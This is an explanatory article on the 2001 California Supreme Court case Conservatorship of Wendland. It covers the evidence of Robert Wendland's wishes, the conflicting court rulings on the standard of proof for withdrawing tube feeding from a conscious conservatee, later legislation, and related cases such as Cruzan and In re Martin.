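# Conservatorship of Wendland: whether a disabled man's earlier informal wishes should govern his care

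## What happened to Robert Wendland, and what was known of his wishes?

*Conservatorship of Wendland* is a 2001 decision of the California Supreme Court in a family dispute over whether to stop feeding a disabled man through a tube. Robert Wendland, a salesman from Stockton, California, had survived a road accident in 1993 with severe brain damage. He was conscious, but he could not speak, swallow or make decisions about his own care. His wife Rose wanted to stop the feeding and let him die, which she believed he would have chosen. His mother Florence and his sister Rebekah Vinson wanted it to go on. Robert had left no written instructions, so the case came to rest on a few remarks that his family remembered from the last months before the accident, and on how much proof a court should want before it acts on remarks like those. The court ruled against Rose. (The judges used first names because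 so many of the parties shared a surname, and the same is convenient here.)

### The accident and what came back

Robert and Rose married in 1978 and had three children. In Time's *When a Coma Isn't One*, Rose described him as a self-taught mechanic who read constantly and liked to take the children boating. *Michael Martin and Robert Wendland* (Nelson and Cranford, 1999) describes him as a quiet man whom some people thought a workaholic. Lawrence Nelson was Rose's lawyer on appeal and Ronald Cranford, a neurologist, was an expert witness in the case, so neither is neutral.

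On 29 September 1993 Robert, then 42, rolled his truck at high speed while drunk. No other vehicle was involved. His blood alcohol was twice the legal limit, according to an American news report that katolsk.no (2001) reprinted. He lay in a coma for about sixteen months, and Rose visited him every day. She was the first to notice signs of a response, in late 1994 or early 1995, and she alerted the doctors and nurses.

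Robert then had intensive therapy. The fullest account of the results is a medical evaluation quoted in the Supreme Court's unanimous opinion, *Conservatorship of Wendland* (Werdegar, 2001). At his best, between February and July 1995, Robert could throw and catch a ball, turn pages, draw circles and the letter R, and drive an electric wheelchair with help. He could also pick out a requested block from four coloured ones and follow a two-step command, such as closing his eyes and opening them when he heard the number three. For a while he communicated by blinking, but no method of communication ever worked consistently.

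The California Court of Appeal's February 2000 decision, *Conservatorship of the Person of Robert Wendland*, describes the same months more bleakly. Robert grasped and released the ball, and he performed every task only after "excruciatingly repetitive prompting and cuing" by therapists. The judges wrote that he never smiled and that the little emotion he showed was negative and combative. He was paralysed on the right side, weak on the left, incontinent, and prone to pneumonia and bladder infections. The doctors who testified expected no further cognitive recovery. He later lost some of the abilities he had regained, apparently because the hospital cut back his therapy.

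### The medical and legal terms

Doctors distinguish Robert's condition, the minimally conscious state, from a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness of self or surroundings. A minimally conscious patient shows slight, intermittent signs of awareness. Nelson and Cranford quote criteria drafted by a group of rehabilitation and brain specialists. The patient must do at least one of four things, clearly enough for observers to recognize and either repeatedly or for a sustained period: follow simple commands, give yes-or-no responses, speak intelligibly, or make non-reflexive movements in response to the surroundings. The yes-or-no responses count even if they are wrong, so the diagnosis establishes that a patient has some awareness but not how much he understands.

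The term was new in the 1990s, and Florence's side distrusted it. Her lawyer, Janie Hickok Siess, said on television that Cranford and his colleagues had made it up "to move the line" on whom the law allows to die. The remark appears in *Robert Wendland and The Media*, a collection of broadcast excerpts from the disability magazine Ragged Edge. The specialists conceded that the vegetative and minimally conscious states might be points on one continuum, and that their choice of behaviours was "relatively arbitrary". The California Court of Appeal declined to settle the argument over the label. It did not need to, since the medical witnesses agreed that Robert was conscious to some degree.

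Nobody in the case disputed that a competent adult in California may refuse medical treatment, even treatment that keeps him alive. The courts count tube feeding, which supplies food and water through a tube, as medical treatment. When an adult cannot decide for himself, a court can appoint a conservator to decide for him, and he becomes the conservatee. An adult can prepare for this while still competent by making an advance directive, which gives formal instructions or names a decision-maker, but Robert had not made one.

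Without a directive, the conservator needs another basis for the decision. Under substituted judgment, the conservator decides as the patient would have if he were able. Under the best interest standard, usually used when the patient's wishes are unknown, the conservator decides by what is good for him. The California Court of Appeal noted that some courts also allow a mixed test when the evidence of his wishes is trustworthy but thin. The conservator may then stop treatment if the burdens of continued life also outweigh its benefits.

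Whichever basis applies, a court has to decide how sure it must be of the facts. Most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which requires a high probability that the claim is true, with no substantial doubt.

### The fourth operation

In the first half of 1995, Robert received food through a tube that surgeons had placed through his abdominal wall into his small intestine. The tube came out several times, and Rose agreed to three operations to replace it, each under general anaesthetic. In July, the doctors asked for her consent a fourth time. She refused, saying that Robert would not want to go through it again.

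It is not entirely clear how the tube came out. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal both described it as "dislodged", but Rose's lawyer, Nelson, wrote in *Persistent Indeterminate State* (2003) that Robert had pulled it out four times. If he did, that might look like a refusal of the feeding, but it might equally have been a confused and restless man's reaction to something uncomfortable in his side. Neither court treated it as evidence of what he wanted.

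Rose had talked the decision over with her daughters and Robert's brother Michael Hofer, and all of them thought Robert would have refused the operation even if he needed it to live. His treating physician, Ronald Kass, supported her, as did the county ombudsman for patients in long-term care. Kass nonetheless put in a temporary tube through the nose while the hospital's ethics committee considered the matter. All twenty committee members approved Rose's decision, without having spoken to Florence or Rebekah. According to *Wendland v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1996), an earlier appellate ruling in the dispute, the plan was to move Robert to a convalescent hospital and remove the tube there. He would have died between six and thirty days later.

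Florence learned of this from an anonymous telephone call, and she and Rebekah went to court to stop it. They also asked for an independent lawyer to represent Robert. The trial judge refused, doubting that a lawyer could communicate meaningfully with him, but the Court of Appeal ordered the appointment in 1996. The lawyer looked into the case and sided with Rose.

So Rose had the support of the children, Robert's brother, his doctor, the ethics committee and his own lawyer. Florence and Rebekah were the only relatives who opposed her in court, and disability-rights and anti-euthanasia groups backed them. The two women may not have known Robert's mind well. Nelson and Cranford cite uncontradicted testimony that he was estranged from both, that neither had been in his home for ten years, and that he had refused to attend Rebekah's wedding. But Florence visited him in hospital every week, and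 sang and read to him. "I enjoy his company," she told a reporter quoted by katolsk.no. "I'm sure he enjoys mine."

Both women also described Robert in public in ways the medical evidence does not support, so neither account is a reliable guide to his abilities. In television coverage from January 2001, excerpted in Ragged Edge, Florence said that he painted, bowled and kissed her hand on request, and was learning golf. Rose said that he was "actually brain dead" and that his movements towards a ball were involuntary.

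### What Robert had said before the accident

The evidence of Robert's earlier wishes comes mainly from two conversations. The first was about three months before the accident, when Rose's father was on life support and close to death from gangrene. The family had his respirator turned off, and Robert told Rose she had made the right choice. As she remembered it, he said "I would never want to live like that", and added that he would not want his children to see him in that state. Under cross-examination, Rose agreed that he had been speaking of her father, who "wouldn't want to live like a vegetable" or in a coma.

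Robert took the death hard and began drinking heavily. Five days before the accident, Rose asked Robert's brother Michael to speak to him about it. Robert came home to find Michael there and was angry at the interference. The California Court of Appeal noted that Robert had been drinking, while the trial judge described him as apparently recovering from a night of drinking. Werdegar presents three witnesses' accounts of what followed.

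Rose remembered Michael warning that one day she would telephone him about a terrible accident. Robert answered that she knew his feelings, and said, "Don't let that happen to me. Just let me go." Michael remembered warning Robert more specifically that he would kill himself or someone else, or end up in hospital "like a vegetable". He said Robert begged him to prevent that, whatever else he did, and added, "Don't let them do that to me." Katie, Robert's daughter, remembered her father saying that he would not want to live if he could not provide for his family, enjoy the outdoors, feed himself, talk or communicate.

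These accounts do not contradict each other, and people who hear the same quarrel do remember different parts of it, but the differences matter. The words "let me go" appear only in Rose's version, where Robert is replying to a general warning about an accident. Michael's version names a condition, being a vegetable, but Robert was never in a vegetative state. Katie's version fits Robert's condition best by far, because only hers describes losses he actually suffered: he could not feed himself, talk or reliably communicate. The Court of Appeal left her version out of its statement of the facts. The trial judge, whose findings rested on the word "vegetable", did not discuss it in the passages that the higher courts quoted.

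The California Court of Appeal recorded further testimony from Rose that Werdegar left out of her summary. Rose conceded that Robert had never described the condition he was now in. She also testified that he had made it "clear" that under no circumstances would he want to live if he needed diapers, life support or a feeding tube, or if he could not be a "husband, father, provider". On its face this covers his situation almost exactly, but it reads as Rose's account of what he meant, with few of his own words. The evidence from his brother Michael about feeding tubes has a similar weakness. Nelson and Cranford write that Robert told Michael he would not want to be kept going on feeding tubes and machines, but the Court of Appeal said more cautiously that Michael *believed* this was what Robert had meant.

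All of this came from evidence presented by Rose and Robert's lawyer. The trial judge ruled against Rose as soon as they had finished, so Florence and Rebekah never had to present their own evidence. According to Nelson and Cranford, Florence and Rebekah maintained that Robert would not have wanted to defy God by committing suicide and end up in hell. Robert did read the Bible to relax, but neither appellate court's account of the evidence includes a remark from him expressing that view.

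### What Robert showed afterwards

There is even less evidence of Robert's present wishes, and it comes from people who watched him in the hospital. Kass testified that Robert could express "certain desires". When he tired of therapy he was adamant, and he would strike out or refuse the task. His neurologist, Donald Kobrin, said that Robert recognised certain caregivers and would let only them bathe him. Kobrin thought he had enough function to choose whether to follow a command. In 1995 a court investigator got no intelligible reply from him but noted that he was cooperating in therapy and enjoyed the taste of a lemon and an orange. The investigator recommended giving him more time, as Sims recounts.

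Other experts, called in support of Rose's decision, considered the same behaviour very low-level. They thought Robert had learned, through cues and constant repetition, to respond to a stimulus with a movement, as an animal can, and so seemed to understand what he was doing but did not. The parties also disagreed about whether he recognised his family.

The most direct attempt to find out what Robert wanted took place on 29 April 1997. Kass used a yes/no board, which speaks the word "yes" or "no" when the patient touches the matching button. He began with questions whose answers he could check, such as whether Robert was sitting up or lying down, and Robert got most of them right. Kass then asked questions that only Robert could answer. Robert indicated that he was in pain, though not in his legs or buttocks. He also indicated that he wanted to be left alone, to have no more therapy, and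 to get into his chair and not go back to bed. When Kass asked, "Do you want to die?", Robert did not answer. He then indicated that he was angry, but not at anybody.

Nobody knows how much of this Robert understood. Kass believed that Robert had followed some of the questions but probably not all, and admitted that he had no way to verify it. As far as Kass knew, no one had asked Robert the same questions before, so there were no earlier answers to compare. Robert's speech pathologist, Lowana Brauer, did not comment on this session in particular, but she testified that he used the board mainly as therapy and too inconsistently for the staff to leave it in his room for conversation. The answers also came from a single afternoon at most, and Robert's responses varied from day to day. The Supreme Court nonetheless gave the missing answer some weight.

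Diane Coleman of the disability group Not Dead Yet, one of Florence's supporters, went further. She said in the National Catholic Register's *'Involuntary Euthanasia' Testing the Law's Limits* (1999) that Robert was expressing a desire to live "by his actions and his gestures". No party made that argument in the Court of Appeal, and the judges found no evidence in the record that he had objected to the tube's removal.

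### From the restraining order to the ruling

- **August 1995.** Florence and Rebekah obtained a temporary restraining order. On 8 August Rose asked the court to make her Robert's conservator, with authority to stop the feeding.
- **11 September 1995.** The court appointed her but withheld that authority, and ordered the therapy to continue.
- **1996.** The Court of Appeal ordered the trial court to appoint a lawyer for Robert.
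- **October to December 1997.** Judge Bobby McNatt heard the evidence. He announced his decision against Rose in December, according to the law-firm newsletter *Lack Of Advance Directive Contributes To Family Tragedy* (1998), and gave his written reasons the following March. Rose stayed on as conservator and kept control of Robert's other treatment.
- **24 February 2000.** The Court of Appeal reversed McNatt's decision and sent the case back so that Florence and Rebekah could present their evidence.
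- **30 May 2001.** The California Supreme Court heard argument.
- **17 July 2001.** Robert died of pneumonia at 49, as *News briefs* reported. Rose had refused aggressive treatment of the infection, Nelson writes, and had insisted on every measure to keep him comfortable.
- **9 August 2001.** The Supreme Court ruled anyway. The question was likely to arise again, the judges reasoned, and patients in such poor health tend to die before a court can answer it.

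## Why did the courts disagree, and what did the final ruling decide?

All three courts that ruled on Rose's request required clear and convincing evidence, but they disagreed about what she had to prove.

| Court | What Rose had to prove | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial court (Judge McNatt), 1998 | That Robert would want to die in these circumstances, or that stopping the feeding was in his best interest | Rose lost |
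| Court of Appeal, 2000 | That she had decided in good faith, on medical advice, after considering his wishes and best interest | Rose won, subject to Florence's evidence |
| Supreme Court, 2001 | That Robert wished to refuse the treatment, or that stopping it was in his best interest | Rose lost |

### The trial judge and the Court of Appeal

McNatt dealt with the law before he heard the evidence. No California court had yet ruled on a conservator's plan to let a conscious patient die, so he used electroconvulsive therapy as the nearest comparison. Before doctors may give that therapy to an unwilling conservatee, a court needs clear and convincing evidence that he cannot decide for himself. McNatt thought a proposal that would end in death should have to meet at least the same standard. He also put the burden of proof on Rose because, as Werdegar recounts, he thought it more rational to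 ask "why?" of the person proposing to end a life than to ask "why not?" of the person objecting.

McNatt then found clear and convincing proof that Rose had acted in good faith, on medical evidence, with Robert's likely wishes in mind. He also found no reasonable chance that Robert would return to "cognitive and sapient life". According to the California Court of Appeal, he had a "strong suspicion" that Robert would have wanted to die. But he refused Rose's request. Without clearer guidance from the Legislature or the higher courts, he preferred to err on the side of caution, and he knew that other conservators might have less noble motives than Rose. A strong suspicion might well have been enough under the preponderance standard, but McNatt did not have to decide that.

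The three appeal judges agreed with McNatt that Rose bore the burden of proof and had to meet a high standard of proof, but they thought he had asked the wrong question. They wrote that courts and commentators tend to confuse what a party must prove with how firmly she must prove it. In their view, Rose did not have to prove that Robert had ever expressed a desire to die in circumstances like these. The law left it to the conservator, not the judge, to decide what was in Robert's best interest. A court only had to check that she had decided honestly and considered the right things, and McNatt had already found that she had.

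The high standard protects the patient much less in this version. It can protect against a conservator who is dishonest or who never thought about the patient's wishes, but not against one who is sincere and mistaken.

### Section 2355 before and after 1999

The appeal judges took their test from section 2355 of California's Probate Code, which covers medical decisions by conservators. From 1979 until mid-2000, the section gave a conservator "exclusive authority" to consent to any treatment he "in good faith based on medical advice determines to be necessary", but it did not mention refusing treatment.

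A different panel of the Court of Appeal had filled that gap in *Conservatorship of Drabick* (1988). Mr Drabick had been in a persistent vegetative state for five years. His conservator wanted to remove his feeding tube, and nobody opposed this in the trial court. The panel reasoned that a power to consent must include a power to withhold consent. In its view, treatment was not "necessary" if it offered no reasonable possibility of a return to cognitive life and the conservator decided in good faith that it was not otherwise in the patient's best interest.

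Under *Drabick*, a patient's informal statements were one factor for the conservator to consider, but they did not bind him, however good the evidence for them. The panel thought it would be "a dangerously unpredictable precedent" if people could exercise a fundamental right unintentionally, through casual statements made years in advance. It also saw that a rule based on such statements would not cover a patient who had never made any.

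A footnote in *Drabick* limited its reasoning to patients with no reasonable hope of returning to cognitive life. Robert already had some cognitive life, but the appeal judges in his case extended *Drabick* to him anyway, partly because section 2355 contained no such limit. They interpreted "cognitive and sapient life" as the capacity to make one's own decisions, which Robert would not regain. They also argued that the case for letting someone refuse treatment on a patient's behalf is just as strong when the patient is conscious, because he can suffer, and a court that forbade refusal might condemn him to years of suffering.

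Under section 2355, a conservator may require treatment "whether or not the conservatee objects", words that remain in the California Probate Code today. The judges did not decide whether a conservator could also stop life-sustaining treatment over the conservatee's objection, since they had found no objection from Robert.

By then the Legislature had amended the section. The new version, passed in 1999 and in force from 1 July 2000, requires the conservator to follow the conservatee's health care instructions "and other wishes to the extent known". The best interest standard applies only when those wishes are not known, and the conservator must then consider the conservatee's personal values. The appeal judges noticed the greater emphasis on wishes but thought it did not change the result, while the Supreme Court thought it mattered a good deal. The Supreme Court applied the new version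 because an order limiting a conservator's powers governs her future actions and so must follow current law.

The amendment reversed the *Drabick* approach by making a person's known informal wishes decisive, rather than something for a conservator to weigh. A few spoken remarks can therefore govern a person's care in California without any document, if someone can prove them. But the amended section did not specify how much proof was required.

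### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Werdegar began with a competent adult's right to refuse treatment, which California courts had based on both the common law and the privacy clause of the state constitution. In 1993 the state Supreme Court had upheld this right even for a quadriplegic prisoner who needed artificial food and water to live. Werdegar reasoned that a person keeps the right, in a practical sense, after losing capacity if he used it beforehand in a way the law treats as lasting, such as by leaving instructions or naming someone to decide for him.

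Robert had done neither, so Rose was acting as his conservator and not as his chosen agent. Much of the opinion depends on this difference. An agent gets her authority from a competent person, who presumably chose someone he trusted and who knew his mind, while a conservator gets hers from a court, under the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The court may prefer a spouse or relative, but it may also appoint a stranger or a public official, and it need not follow the conservatee's own nomination. Werdegar accepted that an incapacitated person has a constitutional right to decisions that reflect his interests and values, but not that his conservator could simply exercise his right to refuse treatment for him. She criticised *Drabick* for confusing the two ideas.

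This argument fits conservators in general better than it fits Rose. She had been married to Robert for fifteen years before his accident, and many people never formally appoint their spouse because they assume the spouse will decide anyway. But the court was making a rule for every conservator, including officials who had never met the patient while he was well.

Rose's best argument on the standard of proof came from the California Law Revision Commission, the state body that drafted the amendment. In its official comment on section 2355, the commission wrote that the usual preponderance standard applied because the section specified no special standard: "Proof is not required by clear and convincing evidence." The commission also quoted *Drabick* at length and described court control of these decisions as neither required by statute nor desired by the courts.

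Werdegar conceded that such comments are persuasive evidence of what the Legislature meant, but she doubted that lawmakers had read and endorsed every statement in a 280-page report. That is a rather weak reason for setting aside a direct answer to the question before the court. Her stronger point was that nobody had considered a case like Robert's. The commission's report to the Legislature did not mention withdrawing tube feeding from a conscious patient, and no California court had yet allowed it when the Legislature was considering the amendment.

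Rose replied that the Legislature had rewritten its official findings on life support. The new findings were no longer limited to patients who were terminally ill or permanently unconscious. Werdegar thought it "extremely unlikely" that lawmakers would settle such a controversial subject by deleting a few words. She rejected the commission's comment only in part, and the preponderance standard still governs most medical decisions that conservators make.

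The court justified the higher standard on constitutional grounds. Florence and Rebekah argued that section 2355 would be unconstitutional if it let a conservator end a conscious person's life on a preponderance of the evidence. Under a familiar rule of interpretation, if a statute can be read two ways and one reading raises serious constitutional doubts, judges adopt the other as long as the wording allows it. Section 2355 did not specify a standard of proof, so the court could read a high one into it rather than strike the section down.

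The rights at risk were Robert's right to life and his right to privacy, meaning freedom from unwanted intrusions on his body. If a conservator was wrong about what a conscious patient wanted, the patient might feel himself being starved and dehydrated against his will, with no way to correct the mistake. Werdegar acknowledged that a patient might instead experience the feeding as the intrusion and its withdrawal as a "welcome release". Both courts relied on Robert's ability to feel, but the appeal judges worried about trapping him in a life of suffering, while the Supreme Court worried more about inflicting a death he did not want.

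The justices said McNatt's finding about the evidence of Robert's wishes appeared correct, though they did not strictly need to review it because Rose had challenged only his view of the law. They agreed with McNatt that a remark about not wanting to live "like a vegetable" was not explicit enough for a man who was not in a vegetative state.

Werdegar added that the real question was "whether the conservatee would actually have wished to die". This seems harder to satisfy than her earlier test of whether Robert would have refused the treatment. People can refuse a treatment without wanting to die, and a competent patient who refuses a feeding tube does not have to show that he wishes for death. California courts had already held that stopping life support does not amount to assisting a suicide.

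The remaining question was Robert's best interest. Rose pointed out that the amended section refers to "the conservator's determination" of best interest, and that McNatt had found her determination honest. Werdegar answered that a conservator is an officer of the court, under its supervision, and that Rose conceded judges could review her decision for abuse of discretion. Read literally, the section would let a conservator end the life of anyone a court had found unable to make medical decisions, however mild the disability, if the conservator sincerely thought that person's quality of life was unacceptable. The justices did not believe the Legislature had meant that. They required clear and convincing evidence of best interest too, and found that Rose had offered only her opinion of Robert's quality of life and the evidence of his wishes that they had already rejected.

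The court declined to define the "extreme factual predicates" that might justify letting a conscious patient die in his own best interest, so a conservator who knows nothing of the patient's wishes has no defined test to apply. Werdegar's opinion describes but does not adopt a 1985 New Jersey test, which allows doctors to stop treatment without any evidence of the patient's wishes if he is in such severe, recurring and unavoidable pain that continuing would be inhumane.

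### Whom the ruling covers

Werdegar ended by stating how far the decision reached. Clear and convincing evidence is necessary when all of the following are true:

- The patient is conscious, but a court has found that he cannot make his own health care decisions.
- A court-appointed conservator is deciding for him.
- He has left no formal instructions and has not chosen anyone to decide for him.
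- The conservator proposes to withhold life-sustaining treatment in order to bring about his death.

The rule does not affect patients in a coma or a persistent vegetative state, or people who left legally recognised instructions or chose an agent. It also does not affect conservators' other medical decisions.

"Formal" is slightly misleading here, because California does not always require a written document. A patient can name a decision-maker by telling the doctor in charge of his care, and specific oral instructions about treatment also have legal force. Werdegar relied on both when she answered the objection that a high standard would be unfair to young people and poor people, who are less likely to have documents. But she did not explain how specific a spoken remark must be to count as an instruction and be exempt from the high standard. Someone who had told his family something as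 detailed as what Katie remembered could not be sure whether it would qualify.

The opinion is also unclear about which patients and treatments its ruling covers. It opens by describing the issue as the withdrawal of tube feeding from a conservatee who is "not terminally ill", but its closing statement omits terminal illness and refers to life-sustaining treatment in general. A conscious conservatee who is dying of cancer and depends on a respirator fits only the second description. The lawyers for Rose and Robert asked the court to rehear the case and to modify the opinion, but it refused.

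### The ruling in practice

Most incapacitated patients never have a conservator. Their doctors simply ask the family, which *The Wendland Case* (2002), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes as standard clinical practice. The ruling does not directly govern these patients. Eisenberg and Kelso (2002), in *The Robert Wendland case*, concluded that it sets an easier standard of proof for some of them but leaves many questions unanswered. (Jon Eisenberg had represented medical groups and bioethicists who supported Rose in the Supreme Court.)

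The result is a little strange, because a wife whom a court has examined and appointed can face a heavier burden of proof than a wife no court has examined. If Florence had not gone to court, Kass could have gone ahead with the ethics committee's approval, and no judge would have asked how certain anyone was of Robert's wishes.

California has since written the practice of asking families into law. *Assembly Bill No. 2338* (2022) added section 4712 to the Probate Code, effective 2023. Under that section, the decision belongs first to a surrogate the patient has named, then to an agent under an advance directive, and then to a conservator with medical authority. If there is no such person, the patient's health care provider may choose a surrogate from among the patient's spouse or domestic partner, adult children, parents, adult siblings, adult grandchildren, and other adult relatives or close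 friends. The person chosen must have shown special care and concern for the patient and be familiar with his values, as far as they are known.

Rose, Florence and Rebekah would all have been on that list. Werdegar's argument also contrasts conservators with surrogates the patient chose, and a surrogate chosen by the hospital is neither. Because the patient did not pick her, there is no presumption that he trusted her with the decision. But the high standard does not cover her, since it applies only to conservators.

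The ruling caused more trouble for people who have no friend or relative able and willing to be their conservator, and whose conservator is therefore a county official called a public guardian. In *Medical Decision Making for Publicly Conserved*, Theresa Drought reported on a project that Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics began in 2004. Many of the public guardians and elder-law attorneys interviewed for the project thought *Wendland* had made no difference, and just as many thought it had changed everything. They generally agreed that private conservators ignored it.

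Drought also describes a survey that the California Medical Association sent to public guardians' offices in 2002. Of the 31 counties that replied, out of 58, 12 reported that a conservator could agree to withdraw life support without a special court order, and 19 reported that he could not. The survey has no figures from before 2001, so it cannot show how much of this was due to *Wendland*. Some of it probably was not, since the county policies on resuscitation that Drought examined did not mention the ruling, and their wording seemed to come from a 1983 case about a comatose man. One policy required a doctor to certify that the patient was in a coma or a persistent vegetative state before the guardian would agree to forgo resuscitation, although most dying patients are in neither condition.

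An attempt to clarify the ruling through legislation failed in 2002 because the parties could not agree on what it required. Some thought it concerned only tube feeding for conscious patients who were not terminally ill. Others thought it covered every life-sustaining measure for any conservatee who was not comatose or vegetative. The opinion's opening paragraph supports the first reading, and its conclusion supports the second. The court also left the best interest test undefined. Public guardians are the conservators most likely to need that test, because they often know little or nothing about what the patient wanted.

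The Supreme Court mentioned the rule again in 2020 in *Conservatorship of O.B.*, a dispute over appointing conservators with limited powers, not over ending treatment. Cantil-Sakauye wrote for the court on how appeal courts should review a finding that requires clear and convincing evidence. According to Advocate Magazine's *Appellate Reports*, the matters that require such evidence include whether a conservator can withdraw life-sustaining care. The Legislature has not changed the wording that Werdegar interpreted, and the California Probate Code as published in 2026 shows that section 2355 was last amended in 1999.

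## Was it right to demand so much proof?

Werdegar defended the high standard of proof mainly on the ground that death is final. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a court wrongly lets a patient die, nobody can put the mistake right.
2. If a court wrongly keeps him alive, someone can put it right later by stopping the treatment.
3. Wrongly letting him die is therefore the worse mistake.
4. The more proof a court demands before treatment stops, the fewer patients it will wrongly let die, and the more it will wrongly keep alive.
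5. The court should therefore demand a lot of proof.

Most of the disagreement is about whether stopping later really does put the mistake right.

### Cruzan and Brennan's dissent

The argument comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She was in a persistent vegetative state when her parents asked the hospital to stop her tube feeding. A former housemate remembered her saying she would not want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. Missouri's highest court refused the parents' request because the evidence of her wishes was not clear and convincing, and the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set that standard.

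*Cruzan* left other states, including California, free to demand less proof than Missouri did. Werdegar was not bound by its reasoning but borrowed it because she found it persuasive. Gostin and Weir, in *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan*, thought *Cruzan* almost abandoned federal constitutional protection for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

The majority noted that while a patient stays alive, medicine might advance, new evidence of the patient's wishes might turn up, the law might change, or the patient might die unexpectedly despite the treatment. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, replied that for the patient "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Stopping treatment later does not give back the years in between. He thought the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". He also thought that patients would have weighed the chance of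 a cure for themselves, and that it was no reason to treat them against their will.

Brennan turned out to be wrong about new evidence in Nancy's own case. Within six months, former co-workers came forward with further memories of what she had said, Missouri dropped its opposition, and a judge let her parents stop the feeding. She died that December. So waiting can be useful, but it was less useful to Robert. His doctors expected no further cognitive recovery, and the people who had heard his remarks had already testified. The law changed while he waited, but that didn't help Rose. He died of pneumonia, and although death is on the majority's list, it is odd to count it as correcting a mistake. If Robert would have refused the feeding, he had already been kept alive for six years against his wishes.

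Brennan also warned that a strict rule could lead to deaths. Doctors often start treatment on a slim chance of recovery because they expect to be able to stop if it fails. Families who doubt that anyone will let them stop may refuse to start. Rose agreed to nearly two years of treatment before she refused the fourth operation, and a wife who knew about the *Wendland* ruling might refuse sooner. But Brennan relied on warnings from a presidential commission and a New Jersey court, not on data about what families do.

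It isn't obvious from his dissent that Brennan would have sided with Rose. He argued that treatment could do Nancy no good because she had no thoughts, emotions or sensations, which nobody could say of Robert. He also distinguished a New York case in which the judges had refused to end the treatment of a conscious woman, partly because she could respond to simple questions and might improve.

### How sure should a court be?

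A simple calculation, which none of the courts made, illustrates the disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse the treatment, *D* the harm of withdrawing it from someone who would have wanted it, and *K* the harm of continuing it for someone who would have refused.

If the court allows withdrawal, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it orders treatment to continue, the expected harm is *p* × *K*. Withdrawal is better when the first figure is smaller, which happens when

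*p* > *D* / (*D* + *K*).

If the two harms are equal, the court should allow withdrawal once *p* passes 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. The threshold rises to 0.75 if *D* is three times *K*, and to 0.9 if *D* is nine times *K*. Courts do not attach a number to clear and convincing evidence, but it requires a high probability that leaves no substantial doubt, which must be well above 0.5. A judge who requires clear and convincing evidence is in effect treating a wrongful withdrawal as several times worse than wrongful treatment.

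That is easy to accept if wrongful treatment means a few more weeks in bed while the court makes sure. It is harder to accept for a conscious man like Robert, who was expected to survive for many years if the feeding continued, according to *The Wendland Case*. But a long life expectancy also increases the harm of wrongly stopping treatment, since a man who wanted to live would lose those years.

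So the threshold depends on how bad the unwanted years would be. Suppose Robert had six years left, each year he wanted and lost counts as 1, and the experience of dying against his will counts as 3, so that *D* is 9. If an unwanted year is half as bad as a lost year, *K* is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. If it is equally bad, *K* is 6 and the threshold is 0.6. If it is twice as bad, because he is in pain or constantly distressed, *K* is 12 and the threshold falls to about 0.43, below the ordinary civil standard. These numbers are invented, but the argument from irreversibility does not rule out the last case.

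The Supreme Court did not try to estimate *K*. Werdegar responded to the possibility that Robert found the feeding intrusive by saying that treatment is reversible. She described Rose's best-interest evidence as mere personal opinion, a description Nelson called "grossly inaccurate and unfair". Nelson said that two independent medical experts had examined Robert for his court-appointed lawyer, and that both found he showed only frustration, pain, discomfort, irritability, aggression and unhappiness.

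Nelson was Rose's lawyer, and "nothing but" is too strong, because a court investigator had noted Robert enjoying the taste of fruit. Nelson's complaint still seems largely right. The medical report that Werdegar herself quoted lists "general dysphoria", meaning persistent low or unhappy mood, along with agitation and aggressiveness. This may not have been clear and convincing evidence that death was in Robert's best interest, but it was more than a wife's opinion. Some critics put *K* much higher than the courts do. Ouellette's *When Vitalism is Dead Wrong* describes compulsory life-sustaining treatment of patients who cannot decide as discrimination and torture.

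The burden of proof was also unbalanced because it fell entirely on Rose. Florence did not have to prove that Robert would want the feeding or that it was good for him. Brennan made the same complaint about Missouri. When the evidence is poor on every point, as it often is, the feeding continues even though no one has shown a reason for it beyond the risk of error.

### Michael Martin

The case closest to Robert's is the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Martin* (1995). Michael Martin suffered a severe head injury in a car accident in January 1987. He could not walk or talk and depended on a feeding tube. He had been married to Mary since 1972, and they had three children. In 1992, while he was in hospital with an obstructed bowel, Mary asked the hospital's ethics committee whether the feeding could stop. The committee approved but required a court order. It had not consulted Michael's other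 relatives or the staff of the rehabilitation centre where he lived. His mother and sister opposed Mary in court.

The doctors disagreed about how much Michael could do. One said he had no voluntary control of his limbs and no meaningful interaction with his surroundings. Another said he recognised faces, responded emotionally and nodded in answer to questions. This doctor thought Michael seemed content, and reported that he had indicated "no" when asked whether he ever felt he did not want to go on living. The trial judge visited Michael and saw him move an arm and a leg on command. Most of the experts agreed that he could follow only very short, simple questions and could not decide on his treatment.

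The evidence of Michael's earlier wishes was much better than the evidence of Robert's. Mary described conversations in the years before the accident, several of them prompted by films about accidents, terminal illness or nursing homes. Some of the people in the films could not feed or dress themselves, and Michael said he would never want to live like that. He made her promise not to let him live if he could not be "the person I am right now", and told her he would haunt her if she broke the promise. Their last conversation took place a few weeks before the accident, when Mary was about to have surgery and they exchanged promises. Michael's sister had no reason to doubt that these conversations had happened, and his mother agreed that he would not have wanted to be helpless and dependent.

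Two co-workers weakened Mary's case. They remembered Michael saying he would not want to live in a vegetative state, but they did not think he had meant a condition like his present one.

The trial judge at first refused Mary's request because Michael had put nothing in writing. After an appeal court sent the case back, the judge found clear and convincing evidence that Michael would have refused the treatment, and the appeal court agreed. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one. Justice Conrad Mallett wrote that "if we are to err, we must err in preserving life." He said a patient's earlier statements must show a serious, consistent decision to refuse treatment in "these exact circumstances, or circumstances highly similar", and he gave little weight to reactions to other people's suffering.

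Justice Charles Levin dissented. The ethics committee, Michael's court-appointed guardian and both lower courts had all accepted the evidence, and he thought the majority had replaced their judgment with its own. He also relied on a doctor's testimony that ordinary people who talk about being a "vegetable" usually mean a range of conditions in which a person depends on others for basic needs.

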